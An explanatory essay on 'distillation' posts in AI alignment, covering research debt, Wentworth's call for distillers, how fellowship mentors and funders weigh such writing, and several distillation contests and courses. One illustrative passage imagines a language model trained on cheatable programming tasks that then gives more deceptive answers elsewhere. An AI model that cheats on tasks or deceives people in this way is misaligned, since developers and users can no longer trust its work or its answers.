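# Distillation posts about alignment research as evidence of a writer's ability

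## Alignment research, its write-ups and the people who judge them

A distillation post is a blog or forum post that explains existing AI alignment research more clearly than the original does. Newcomers write these posts to learn the material and to save later readers some effort. They also list the posts when they apply for fellowships, jobs and grants. Reviewers then have to judge how much a clear explanation of someone else's idea shows about the writer's ability.

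Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. In experimental work, researchers train or test language models and measure, for example, how often the models give deceptive answers or cheat on a task. Other work is theoretical and draws on mathematics, decision theory and philosophy. Papers usually appear first on arXiv, a public repository that does not require peer review. Much of the writing that isn't in papers appears on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and its companion site the Alignment Forum, where only approved members can post directly. The large AI laboratories also publish results on their own blogs.

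Outsiders find much of this writing hard to follow. A forum post may be the fifth in a series and use terms that its author coined in the first, such as "mesa-optimizer", which means a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Experimental papers require fluency in machine learning, theoretical posts may require logic or game theory, and few newcomers have both. No referee or editor makes researchers revise their forum posts for clarity, and they often post while they are still working out what they think.

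### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017) named the general problem in *Research Debt*. Olah wrote the essay and Carter illustrated it for Distill, an online journal that specialised in clear explanations of machine learning. They compare a field to a mountain built up by earlier researchers, which each new researcher has to climb before adding a stone at the top. They regard the difficulty of the climb as a debt, whereas most people take it as a measure of how much the field has achieved. The analogy is with the technical debt that programmers run up when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later.

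The essay lists four forms of this debt, which LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* quotes:

- Poor exposition: often no good explanation of an important idea exists, so every reader has to struggle with it afresh.
- Undigested ideas: most ideas start out rough, and they stay hard until somebody finds the right analogies and language for them.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field tends to keep the first formalism that anyone wrote down. One of the essay's examples is the convention in physics that makes an object with extra electrons negative.
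- Noise: papers arrive in great numbers, and a reader who wants one sentence about each has to fight the paper to get it. Olah and Carter think that experts experience research debt mainly in this form.

The argument behind the list is that the more effort a writer puts into explaining an idea, the less effort readers need to understand it. Olah and Carter call both kinds of effort interpretive labour, a term they borrowed. The writer does this work once, while every reader has to do it separately. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved roughly 30 hours in total.

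The same reasoning implies a limit on the size of a field whose members all follow one another's work. If each of N researchers spends time *a* explaining their own ideas and time *b* understanding each colleague's, each spends about *a* + *bN* in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has 200 hours a year for this, spends 20 of them explaining, and needs 2 hours per colleague. She can keep up with 90 colleagues. If everyone spent 40 hours explaining and this cut the reading to 1 hour per colleague, she could keep up with 160. Olah and Carter argue that beyond the limit people protect themselves by specialising, and that the field fragments as the debt grows.

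"Research Debt", an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, argues that a good explanation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it, and can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery. Olah and Carter therefore doubt that a field can leave the job to non-experts. Both were experienced explainers promoting a journal for such work, and they offer no measurements to support their view. If they are right, a really good distillation is hard to write without deep understanding, which makes it useful evidence of the writer's ability. But most newcomers who write distillations are not yet experts, so either many of their posts fall short of that standard or the standard is too strict.

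Olah and Carter think researchers seldom write better explanations of research mainly because they do not find it worthwhile to divert energy from the pursuit of results. The writer has to do the work that saves other people time. Olah and Carter accept that researchers also have incentives to write obscurely, since it can make work look difficult, hide dull or irreproducible results and slow down competitors, but they say that most good researchers they know do not seem much moved by these incentives. They also doubt that researchers dislike explaining things, since lots of people want to do it. Somebody who wants to specialise in distillation finds no career path, few places to learn and few role models, and Olah and Carter think the underlying problem is that "their work isn't seen as a real research contribution". A reviewer who shares that attitude will give a distillation little credit,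 however many readers it has helped.

Eight years later, Oderinwale (2025) repeated the diagnosis in *Distilling Research at Scale*, writing that explanations were not being produced as fast as knowledge. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already taken up the theme within his field in a 2022 post, "Call For Distillers". Machine learning engineers use "distillation" in an unrelated sense, to mean training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

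### Reviewers and their decisions

An applicant's portfolio is the public work they can show as evidence of ability, such as papers, code and blog posts. A reviewer is anyone who judges that work to make a decision. In alignment, reviewers are usually fellowship mentors, hiring managers, grantmakers or contest judges.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for a twelve-week project, mostly in Berkeley and London. In 2022 it was called SERI MATS. MATS (2026) says it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. Fellows receive a stipend, housing, meals and a computing budget, and about three quarters stay on for another six to twelve months.

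MATS gives its acceptance rate as about 4–7%. Its unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%.

MATS says its strongest candidates show clear commitment to the mission and have credible references and a track record of research or of competence relevant to the mentor's area. Mentors look for evidence that an applicant can learn quickly, conduct strong research and produce meaningful results. MATS counts blog posts as such evidence, alongside publications and open-source projects, and advises applicants to publish them. It also recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as places to share ideas and get feedback. A distillation fits this advice and may well show that its writer learns quickly. It less obviously shows that the writer can conduct research, and MATS gives research experience considerable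 weight. The ideal applicant in its January 2026 call had previous technical research experience, generally at postgraduate level, or an equivalent background in policy, as well as the knowledge of the field that an introductory course provides. MATS encouraged people who lacked some of this to apply anyway.

Mentors at MATS review applications late in the process. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS first collected a general application with short written answers, a reasoning test and the names of two referees. Those who advance in the empirical track, which covers experimental work, then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. From October to early November, mentors review the applications to their own projects, often with interviews and work tests, and rank the people they would like to supervise. According to MATS, a language model did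 the first screening in the summer 2026 round and also graded the materials of those who passed, and 804 applicants reached mentor review. In that round, a language model could therefore have read a distillation in an application well before any person did.

A mentor has to decide whom to supervise for several months. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes how Nanda chooses people for his own group in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internals compute its outputs. He asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and send a write-up with an executive summary. About 32 people would enter a five-week online phase, and about 8 of them would go on to the twelve-week programme, during which he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. A poor choice would therefore take up about 18 hours of his time in meetings alone.

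Hiring managers' first look at an applicant can be very short. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* draws on seven interviews with organisation leaders and talent practitioners, who described hundreds of applications for single roles, including 670 for a special projects position at one organisation. One interviewee reported 30 seconds per CV, and the article cites another account of about five minutes per candidate. These figures are at best a rough guide to the hiring of researchers, because the interviews were few and the article deals mostly with experienced professionals in fields such as policy and operations. For technical employers, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* estimates that most positions attract more than 100 applications. It says that by the end of the hiring process, the company has a candidate's CV and between 3 and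 10 hours of interviews to go on.

Applicants' writing gets much less attention early in the hiring process than later. A 3,000-word post takes more than ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and longer if the subject is technical, so a manager who gives each applicant five minutes does not have time to read it. At that stage the distillation is only a line on a CV. It can count for more later, when a handful of candidates remain and an interviewer has time to read it and ask about it.

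Grantmakers decide whether to pay for a project or for a person's training. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a source of small grants in this area, made more than 820 of them from 2017 onwards, for a total of just under $35 million. One investigator assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold. The managers worked part-time alongside other jobs. In 2026 EA Funds, the parent organisation, closed the Long-Term Future Fund and launched the Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists individuals among the possible recipients, includes training for researchers in the fund's remit, and gives a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. The team expects thousands of applications and has promised quick replies,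 but has not yet committed to a number of days.

A contest judge has the narrower task of deciding which entries deserve a prize. The judge assesses the post itself, while mentors, employers and funders use it to predict what its writer will do next, often in a different sort of work. A judge can therefore be right to reward a clear post by someone who would make a poor researcher, and a mentor who agrees that the post is good can still turn that person down. Judges also have limited time. Reading a hundred 3,000-word entries carefully once would take about half a working week, before any discussion of the winners.

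### The likelihood ratio

For the reviewers who have to make predictions, the useful question about any item in a portfolio is how strongly it separates able applicants from the rest. "Able" here means able to do the work for which the reviewer is selecting. The likelihood ratio measures that separation. It is the probability of the evidence if the applicant is able, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the applicant is not:

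likelihood ratio = P(evidence | able) ÷ P(evidence | not able)

Suppose that 60% of able applicants could write a given piece, that only 10% of the others could and, for simplicity, that everyone who could write it does. An able applicant is then six times as likely as any other to have written it. Suppose also that a reviewer believes, before opening the portfolio, that an applicant has a 20% chance of being able. In a pool of 100 such applicants, 20 are able, and 12 of them have written the piece. Of the other 80, 8 have written it. Since 12 of the 20 people who wrote the piece are able, seeing it raises the reviewer's estimate from 20% to 60%.

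The calculation is a single multiplication when done in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 6 to 4, which is 60% again. The prior matters as much as the ratio. With a prior of 5%, the same piece raises the reviewer's estimate only to 24%.

A ratio of 1 means that the piece is no evidence of ability. Even a piece that takes a lot of work has a ratio near 1 if able applicants and the others are about equally likely to produce it. The absence of a distillation is weak evidence when few people write one. Suppose that only one in ten of those who could write it does so, and that this rate is the same for able applicants and the others. The probability of having written one falls to 6% for able applicants and 1% for the others, and the ratio for an applicant who has written one is still 6. But 94% of able applicants and 99% of the others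 have not written one, so a reviewer who finds no distillation in a portfolio should lower the estimated probability that the applicant is able only from 20% to about 19%.

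## What counts as a distillation

People in alignment use "distillation" for several kinds of writing, from a two-paragraph summary of a paper to a long tutorial with the writer's own examples. These take different abilities, so a reviewer can't tell how strong a piece of evidence a distillation is without knowing which kind the applicant wrote. Much of the current usage goes back to a post in which John Wentworth asked people to write distillations.

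### Wentworth's two kinds of distiller

Wentworth published *Call For Distillers* on 4 April 2022. LessWrong lists it with 44 comments and 209 points, the site's weighted count of votes. He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at explaining their results clearly, and that even the better writers lose time doing so. He gave the example of his own recent work on formalising abstractions, meaning summaries of a system that leave out most of its detail. He had the rough mathematics about two months before the post came out. He spent the time in between working on the explanation, and still didn't think it was very good.

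Wentworth described two roles. One is the independent distiller, who works alone from other people's published research. She explains why the researcher wanted the result and what it is for, comes up with new examples, finds the "key intuitive story" behind the argument and shows how that story fits the intended application. Wentworth named Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment arguments, as an existing example, though he had in mind a more technical audience than Miles's.

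An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. It can also speed up the research, because a good example sometimes helps the researcher develop the idea. Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. A commenter noted that a job then open in infra-Bayesianism, a difficult mathematical theory of learning under uncertainty, looked like an adjunct distiller role.

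Wentworth believed that Xu did this work with the aim of later doing technical research. He thought this was a good strategy and expected many people to follow it, but he also expected that people who specialised in distillation for the long term would get better at it. When a fellowship mentor reads a newcomer's distillation, the writer usually hopes, like Xu, to move on to technical research.

For both roles, Wentworth thought the scarce abilities were these:

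- inventing intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument;
- extracting the core story from the mathematics;
- conveying technical intuitions in words and drawings to a wider audience;
- doing most of the work of communication oneself, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to.

An adjunct also has to write decent things quickly without too much perfectionism, and an independent distiller has to work without much help. Anyone can try the independent role by choosing some research and explaining it. Wentworth called it a very legible job because it soon yields example pieces to show in a grant application. He suggested applying to the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later that year. He warned that a beginner might need practice before producing very good distillations.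 He wrote that would-be adjuncts should ask a researcher for the role, and that they could first prove themselves by distilling some of that researcher's public work or interviewing the researcher about it.

The grant in this advice would fund more distilling, so the finished pieces are samples of the work the funder is paying for. They support an application for a research fellowship less directly, and Wentworth did not claim otherwise. He later agreed with a critic that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck to getting more good distillations. But he maintained that good explainers should be unusually easy to identify, since their work is public and people with less expertise can judge it. He thought the main trap was that readers may think they have understood something when they haven't, and that trying to use the idea would mostly expose this.

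### Competing definitions

Wentworth described the distiller's job but only loosely defined what a distillation is. One reader took him to mean that a distiller presents the ideas of a single existing work, or of one person, more clearly or concisely. This is the narrowest definition in use. It is practical because a reviewer can compare the post with its source and see what the writer changed.

LessWrong defines distillation more broadly, as making a complex subject easier to understand, and doesn't limit the writer to one source. It defines pedagogy as the method and practice of teaching. One forum user distinguished distillation from pedagogy by what the explainer leaves behind. A teacher can answer questions and correct a confused student, but someone reading a written explanation has only the text to rely on.

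In *Calling for Student Submissions*, EA UC Berkeley, the university's effective altruism group, invited students to enter a 2022 contest for distillations of posts, papers and research agendas. The group asked students to say on the entry form which ideas or sections needed distilling, so an entry could cover part of a post, a whole post or several. Students had to explain the research more clearly and add a new example or application. They could also propose a further solution to the problem that the research addressed. Rearranging an author's sentences can meet the single-work definition if the result reads better, but not the contest's, which requires an example or application that isn't in the source.

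The organisers of the Distillation for Alignment Practicum, a six-week study group that they launched in the same year, went much further. Their draft curriculum had several types of distiller or distillation:

- Propagators bring existing ideas to more people, and the organisers' example was again Rob Miles.
- Bushwhackers cut a path through confusing material. One suggested exercise was to explain how a "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point at which an AI system's capabilities outrun its alignment, would look in current machine learning.
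- Rosetta Scribes translate a problem into the language of another field and back again, for instance from interpretability into chaos theory.
- Field mapping sets out a debate, such as the one about when very capable AI will arrive, and gives the arguments for each branch.
- Trailblazers had the loosest brief, which included inventing new ways to distil.

A commenter told the organisers that these examples confused him because they seemed to cover any understandable piece that presents ideas intuitively and perhaps draws on many works. He could not see how this differed from conceptual research (research that relies more on argument than on experiment) by someone trying hard to write clearly. If there was no difference, he thought the word "distillation" had become "hopelessly stretched". He asked for a definition with clear examples of what did and didn't count.

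One of the organisers called this a great point and said he had low confidence in the scheme, which he had put together from discussions about what good science communication would look like. He said the classic distillation rewrites a post for clarity and combines propagating with bushwhacking. He proposed that any distillation takes existing research and "reinterprets it in a new light". He also defended the odd names, arguing that "I'm bushwhacking this post" is more informative than "I'm distilling it".

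His reply gave the commenter a definition but no examples of what it excludes. It excludes very little, because most conceptual research looks at earlier ideas in a new way. One possible limit comes from an essay from the practicum's side, which argues that re-examining a research agenda in this way usually ends in open questions that the writer does not go on to formalise or answer. That limit would exclude a paper with a new theorem. It would still include a good deal of research, since many researchers regard choosing the right question as the hardest part of their work.

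Newcomers took up the broader sense. In *Getting started at distillations*, Joyee, a Berkeley undergraduate, asked LessWrong's readers to criticise a first attempt. Joyee had explained "Scaling Laws for Transfer", a machine learning paper on how much training on one kind of data helps a model with another, and related it to efforts to automate alignment research. A post like this can get the paper wrong, or explain it correctly but connect it only weakly to automated alignment research. The single-work definition covers only the explanation of the paper, and a reviewer would have to read the connection as a small piece of conceptual research.

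### Neighbouring kinds of writing

Distillations are easier to tell apart from similar genres if every writer starts from the same paper. Suppose a 40-page paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they asked it questions unrelated to programming, 2% of its answers were deceptive before the training and 15% after it.

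- An abstract-like summary gives the set-up and the two percentages in 150 words. A reader who wonders how the researchers decided that an answer was deceptive will not find out.
- A distillation goes through one programming task and one of the later questions and explains the grading. It also explains why the rise matters: a model that had learned only a trick for passing tests would have had no reason to start lying about history.
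- A survey gives the paper a paragraph among forty others and compares its result with similar experiments. The reader learns where the paper belongs in the field and little about how the experiment worked.
- A critique argues that the paper is wrong or overstated, perhaps because the graders counted honest mistakes as deception.
- A replication trains a model again by the same method and reports a fresh number, say 9%.
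- A popular explanation tells the general public that a model which learns to cheat at one thing may become dishonest elsewhere, and probably leaves out the grading and the control conditions.

These categories overlap. A fair critique has to explain its target first, and a replication report often contains the clearest available account of the original method. Whether a piece counts as a distillation depends on its main purpose. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that science communicators often put entertainment before accuracy and mislead people by accident, while a distiller tries to understand the ideas deeply and is useful mainly to researchers. Wentworth drew a less sharp line between distillation and popular writing, since he counted Miles as a distiller despite his wider audience.

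Academics may not recognise the genre. Another commenter had rewritten a chapter from a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with more examples and full credit to its author. When the commenter described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, several people replied that it would be plagiarism and that nobody who considered it was fit for graduate school. The commenter explained that a literature review combines many sources into a new structure, whereas a distillation keeps the structure of one source and changes the language, which can look like copying to someone who doesn't read closely. This is only one anecdote, and some of the hostility came from people who thought "publish" meant publishing in a journal. Somebody else in the discussion expected that a sentence at the top naming the source would satisfy almost any academic. An applicant loses nothing by including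 that sentence, and can add another saying which examples are new.

### Expanding and compressing

Writers disagree about whether a distillation should be shorter than its source. The chemical metaphor suggests that it should, as does some early usage on the forum. *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, which describes a feature the LessWrong team was considering, proposes that users flag meandering comment threads and posts that are much longer than necessary so that someone can condense them. One forum user wanted a compressed version to give people without time for the original its main points, some examples and the assumptions behind them. The same user wanted people who had read the original to be able to skim the compressed version and see every major concept on one page.

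Several commenters on Wentworth's post thought the distillation metaphor was backwards. One observed that a dense proof with hardly any English is already concentrated, and that a good explanation adds diagrams, stories and several approaches to the same step. Another said he could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but that this left the reader with steps that were too large. He proposed "dilution & blending" instead. The main claim of Wentworth's own result, for instance, fits on one line: abstractions as redundant information are equivalent to abstractions as information relevant at a distance. Few readers will get anything from that line without an example. A thermometer shows roughly the same temperature in any corner of a room, so the temperature is redundant information. It is also most of what somebody outside the room needs to know about the air inside, since the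 positions of individual molecules make no practical difference to them.

In *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*, a beginner who had attended a SERI MATS workshop asked how long a distillation should be and how much its writer should cut or add. Wentworth, who led the beginner's stream, had answered briefly that a growing number of distillations just repeated the source or cut it down to its insights, and that a distillation should often be longer than the original. The beginner suggested two scales. A distillation could be expansive or contractive, and it could be explanatory, breaking down difficult paragraphs, or intuitive, offering stories and analogies. The beginner suspected that contractive explanatory distillations might be useless.

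The MATS programme had asked for expansion even earlier. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2021) reported that each participant in the programme's first trial finished by writing "a distillation and expansion" of an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. Hubinger, the trial's only mentor, picked the posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them.

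Expanding and compressing help different readers. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word post takes 40 minutes to read. A 1,000-word version saves 36 of them for a reader who could have followed the original. A 15,000-word version takes an hour, which wastes that reader's time but helps someone who would have given up on the original or spent a weekend on it. The two also give a reviewer different things to examine. Compressing requires judging what matters, but a writer can produce much of a short version by selecting the author's own sentences. A writer who expands has to add material that was not in the source, and a reviewer who knows the subject can check whether the new examples are right.

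### Hard cases

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" and is among the best-known pieces of conceptual alignment research. The beginner who asked about length had written a distillation of its first part. A commenter replied that the paper was already a distillation, because many people in alignment had been using its mental models before anyone wrote them up. The commenter also called it one of the most valuable distillations in the field. This surprised the beginner, who had found every sentence difficult on a first reading.

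The single-work definition excludes this work because there was no single earlier work or person for it to present. The Berkeley contest would have excluded it too, since entries had to start from written research. It easily meets the practicum's definition. If a source can be a set of ideas that people have so far discussed only in conversation, the commenter has a reasonable case. Even then, a reviewer would be foolish to mark the work down as unoriginal, because it introduced definitions and vocabulary that later researchers used. A reviewer also can't call it clearer than the original, because there is no original to compare it with.

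"Finite Factored Sets in Pictures" came out on LessWrong in December 2022 and links back to Wentworth's post. Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework, developed by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, for working out from data which variables come before which. A post that explains them in pictures is a distillation under the single-work and practicum definitions, and under the contest's if it includes a new example. It is harder to judge how much of such a post is the explainer's own work. Some pictures translate a definition symbol by symbol, while others show readers why a theorem has to be true. Drawing the second kind means finding a new way to think about the theorem, which is what Olah and Carter meant when they said that good explanations transform ideas. Posts with either kind of picture count as distillations, so a reviewer has to look at the pictures to tell them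 apart.

Suppose a student explaining a proof notices that its third step doesn't follow. If she mentions this in a note and explains the rest, her post is still a distillation. If she repairs the step and builds the post around the repair, she has written original research, because the post's main purpose has changed. One commenter asked Wentworth whether spotting mistakes should be part of a distiller's job, assuming that people would commission a distillation only once they had some confidence in the claims. But a distiller may be the first person to go through every step. A mathematician in the same discussion compared a branch of geometry where authors have to explain themselves fully with another where incomplete explanations are normal. He said that incomplete explanations sometimes let people move faster, but leave critical points hidden in details that nobody wrote down. He added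 that his complaint was mainly about rigour, and that rigour and explanation don't always go together.

### The line between distilling and original research

The fullest objection to putting distillation in a different category from original research also came from a commenter on Wentworth's post, who disagreed "weakly" with the separation. He argued that original researchers also read something, feel confused and later feel less confused, and that often the only difference is that they don't write up how they got there. A person who studies a paper in order to teach it may also discover that it is wrong, which is original research. He encouraged grantmakers to be impressed by good teaching material even when it is technically unoriginal, and suspected that they already were.

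A second commenter thought the answer depends on what alignment research is like. In mathematics or a hard science, a contribution is usually a new theorem or result, which is still new even if it is explained badly, so discovery is easy to separate from explanation. Much conceptual alignment work looks more like a long argument, with objections, clarifications and retractions spread over blogs, papers and talks. Somebody who restates a position clearly enough for its supporters and critics to finally see where they disagree has moved that argument forward. On this view, a distillation of an experimental paper is easy to tell from a new experiment, but a distillation of a conceptual post may be hard to tell from new conceptual work.

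*Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a blog post that mixes lines from Olah and Carter's essay with another text, distinguishes the two more sharply. It describes distillers as people who go over the same ground repeatedly because they want to understand it, and calls this fundamentally different from the kinds of research that universities support well. The commenters could still be right, because universities may support too narrow a range of research.

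One commenter guessed that a relatively large group of people want to be alignment researchers, wouldn't be good enough to do it very effectively, and might do more good as distillers. This reply is the more awkward one for a reviewer, because if it is right and such people become distillers, a good distillation could come from someone with little aptitude for research. The commenter who had denied the sharp line described his own career, which points the other way. He had spent his first few months in the field writing unoriginal explanations, which he called a great way to learn. By then an active researcher, he had just spent most of another five months explaining things better, and he suspected that he had learned more from the writing than anyone would from the reading.

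## Contests, courses and bounties, and what became of the writers

On 13 April 2022, nine days after Wentworth's call for distillers, the effective altruism group at Berkeley opened its distillation contest to students everywhere. Over the next year and a half, other groups set up a study course, a round of bounties and two paid fellowships for people to explain alignment research. Commenters on Wentworth's post had disagreed about whether good distillers tend to make good researchers. These programs brought many distillers together and had other people judge their work, so they are a natural place to look for evidence on this question.

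### The Berkeley contest

The contest's organiser wanted to give students who might be good at alignment a way to test their fit for it and earn some recognition. The organiser also hoped to reach computer science students who had never heard of the field. The announcement mentioned useful distillations last, and only as a potential benefit.

First prize was $2,500 and second prize $1,250, with up to five further prizes of $500 and up to ten of $250. The organiser suggested that students write for readers a few levels below the original audience. The contest was open to graduate students, but not to professionals or self-taught researchers. The organiser warned one graduate student that the judging might be harsher. The *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* (2022) gave the deadline as 27 May, a week later than in the announcement. It also asked entrants how many extra hours they had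 spent because of the contest, but the organiser's report on the results gives no figures for this.

In all, 165 people filled in an interest form. The organiser received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting revisions and accidental duplicates. Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize for "Understanding Selection Theorems", which explains Wentworth's research programme on the kinds of agent that processes such as evolution or machine learning tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with "The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations", on a machine learning paper about small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. Six other entrants won $500 each and nine won $250 each, bringing the total to 17 cash prizes worth about $9,000. Three more received honourable mentions.

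Because 35% of the entries won money, a reviewer can learn only a limited amount from "prizewinner" on a CV. Suppose 10 of the 48 entrants were able in the reviewer's sense, and the judges gave all 10 a prize. The other 7 prizes then went to people who were not able. If a reviewer knows only that an applicant won a prize, the chance that the applicant is able is 10 in 17, or 59%, compared with 21% for entrants in general. Real judges make mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. A first or second place is much rarer and could be stronger evidence.

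### How the judges scored the entries

Two judges from a panel of five, all of whom worked in alignment, read each entry, for a total of 96 readings, or about 19 per judge. When the contest opened, one commenter worried that a distillation can seem good and still contain subtle misunderstandings that only somebody in the field would catch. Another thought that anyone who had spent about 40 hours on introductory material could judge understanding and rigour reasonably well. The organiser's choice of judges was safer, because a prize for a fluent but mistaken explanation would mislead reviewers who later saw it.

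Some judges mark more generously than others, so the organiser divided each score by the judge's average score. A 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both of their judges. About 12 would have done so if every judge had placed half of the entries above average and the two judges had agreed only by chance. The judges therefore seem to have agreed somewhat about which entries were good, but this is a rough check, and the organiser did not publish the scores.

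To rank the 19, the organiser arranged their adjusted scores in descending order, numbered the places and added up each entry's two place numbers. The lowest total won. Here is the method applied to three invented entries, with all six scores in a single list:

| Entry | Adjusted scores | Places | Total of places | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 and 1.05 | 1 and 6 | 7 | 1.325 |
| B | 1.30 and 1.25 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 1.275 |
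| C | 1.20 and 1.10 | 4 and 5 | 9 | 1.15 |

Entry A has the highest average because one judge loved it, but B wins. Adding places favours work that both judges liked over work that divided them. That is reasonable for a prize, but a mentor looking for one unusual student might prefer to hear about A. The organiser looked separately at entries that one judge had put above average and the other below. One of these had a high enough average to earn a prize. The organiser later traced this to an error in the recorded scores, and the entry received $500.

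Dividing by the average doesn't correct for how widely each judge's scores vary. A judge who averages 40 and never goes above 45 can't produce an adjusted score higher than 1.125. A colleague with the same average who sometimes gives 70 can produce 1.75, so that colleague's favourites will take the top places. The adjustment is also fair only if each judge received a similar batch. A judge who read 19 strong entries would have a high average, and good work in that batch would look ordinary.

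The judges scored entries on depth of understanding, clarity of presentation, concision, originality of insight and accessibility. The announcement had also listed rigour, but the organiser's later description of the rubric does not include it. Judges also gave two marks outside these criteria. The "X-Factor" let them add as many points as they liked to an entry that was exceptional in a way the rubric missed, such as by applying the material brilliantly, though the organiser expected most entries to get none. For the "Subjective Rating", the organiser told judges to ignore the rubric and rate the piece from 1 to 10.

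The organiser was admitting, by including these two marks, that the five criteria might not pick out the best work. This was sensible, since experts can often recognise a good explanation before they can say what makes it good, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A judge's overall impression presumably reflects clarity and depth, so those qualities count twice. A mentor also can't tell whether a winner did well on originality of insight, which matters a good deal in research, or on accessibility, which matters less. If the organiser had published the separate marks, a mentor could have checked this, and could also have seen how closely the five criteria matched the judges' overall ratings.

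Unlimited extra points can have side effects too. Suppose a judge's scores for 19 entries average 40, and the judge then adds 60 points to one of them. The average rises to about 43. An entry with 42 points, which had been above average, is now below it and drops out of the group that both judges favoured, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Adding up places instead of points limits the damage at the top, since a huge score can do no better than first place.

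Berkeley students submitted five of the 48 entries and won three of the top eight prizes. If the prizes had been awarded at random, Berkeley students would have won three or more of them only about 3% of the time. The strength of Berkeley's computer science department may fully explain the result, and a pattern noticed afterwards in so few entries may be chance. But the form asked entrants to put their names in their file titles, and the organiser does not say whether the judges saw the names. A reviewer would give more weight to a contest with anonymous judging.

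### What one favourable judgement can show

The organiser concluded that the contest could distinguish people who might be talented at alignment research "to at least some degree". The main evidence came from a follow-up with Wentworth, after which the organiser reported that the first-prize winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS.

How strongly this supports the conclusion depends on how many of the other entrants were at the same level. If 20% were, a contest that picked its winner at random would have produced a suitable winner 20% of the time, while one that worked well might do so 80% of the time. The favourable judgement would then be four times as probable if the contest worked, which is decent evidence that it did. But the entrants were students who had chosen to spend part of their exam season on a technical paper, so a larger share may already have been suitable. If half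 were, the ratio falls to 1.6, and the judgement is only weak evidence that the contest worked. Nobody seems to have asked whether the entrants who won nothing were suitable too.

If the judgement was Wentworth's, as the organiser's account suggests, he was well placed to notice mistakes, since the winning entry explained his own work. He also taught beginners at SERI MATS and knew what the programme required. But he knew the piece had won, and a researcher may think well of a student who has worked to understand his ideas. Even if he was right, being ready for a training programme is a lower standard than being good at research.

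The organiser also reported that people had asked for the winners' details so that they could invite them to events, and that most of the Berkeley entrants had never had contact with the student group. A couple of these newcomers had since joined its reading groups or come to its socials. The organiser had worked on the contest for 60 to 80 hours, and other people for about 70. The organiser thought this worthwhile if the contest led even a few more people into AI safety.

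### The practicum

The Distillation for Alignment Practicum was a course in distillation. Its organisers began work around the time of Wentworth's post. He told them to rebuild the course from scratch, and they credited him with making it much better. They planned a trial run from mid-September 2022 for 9 to 20 participants, in three to five groups of three or four, each with a facilitator. Applicants needed to have finished an introductory alignment course or have equivalent knowledge.

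Over the six weeks, participants formed a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful, wrote a distillation based on it, and then checked how well the hypothesis had held up.

- In week 1 they discussed what distillations contribute to the field and how to judge the impact of one.
- Week 2 dealt with structure and writing. They read about how successful researchers work and studied what had made some foundational technical papers so compelling.
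- Week 3 was about understanding the source. It covered literature reviews, breaking down complex concepts and building models detailed enough to show how each part affects the rest.
- Weeks 4 and 5 were for writing, with a rough but complete version due at the end of the first and a full post at the end of the second.
- In week 6 they revised their ideas about distillation and discussed how to do such work for a living.

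A facilitator who had watched somebody work for six weeks would have given a reviewer more evidence than a contest entry does, because the facilitator would know whether the person responded to criticism and how much help the post had needed. But the organisers do not appear to have published any results, such as how many participants finished or what they wrote.

### Bounties for public explainers

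Shortly before the practicum began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, offered up to ten writers $2,000 each for explanations aimed at the public and published between 4 August and 31 December 2022. Writers had to assume that their readers had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or anything on LessWrong. Entries had to draw on several sources and cover more ground than those in the Berkeley contest. One of the organisers said in a comment that they did not just want rephrasings of single works. The organisers also ruled out original research and anything they believed to be false or misleading.

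The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* lists topics such as deception, power-seeking behaviour and the use of AI in weapons. One commenter said that a very good piece could take more than 100 hours, so even a winner might earn less than $20 an hour. The same commenter suspected that a few outstanding pieces would have most of the impact, and wanted larger prizes for them. An organiser said the standard was roughly whether the centre would want to use the material for outreach. A writer could meet that standard, which measures usefulness to the public, without being able to follow a difficult proof.

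When the centre announced the bounties, it also released the results of an earlier competition for short arguments about the importance of AI safety. Its staff and 29 volunteers had selected about 80 of the more than 800 submissions. When a reader asked for a ranking of the 80, an organiser answered that they did not have enough data for an accurate one. The Berkeley organiser ranked 19 entries based on two readings of each, so small differences in rank there probably don't mean much either.

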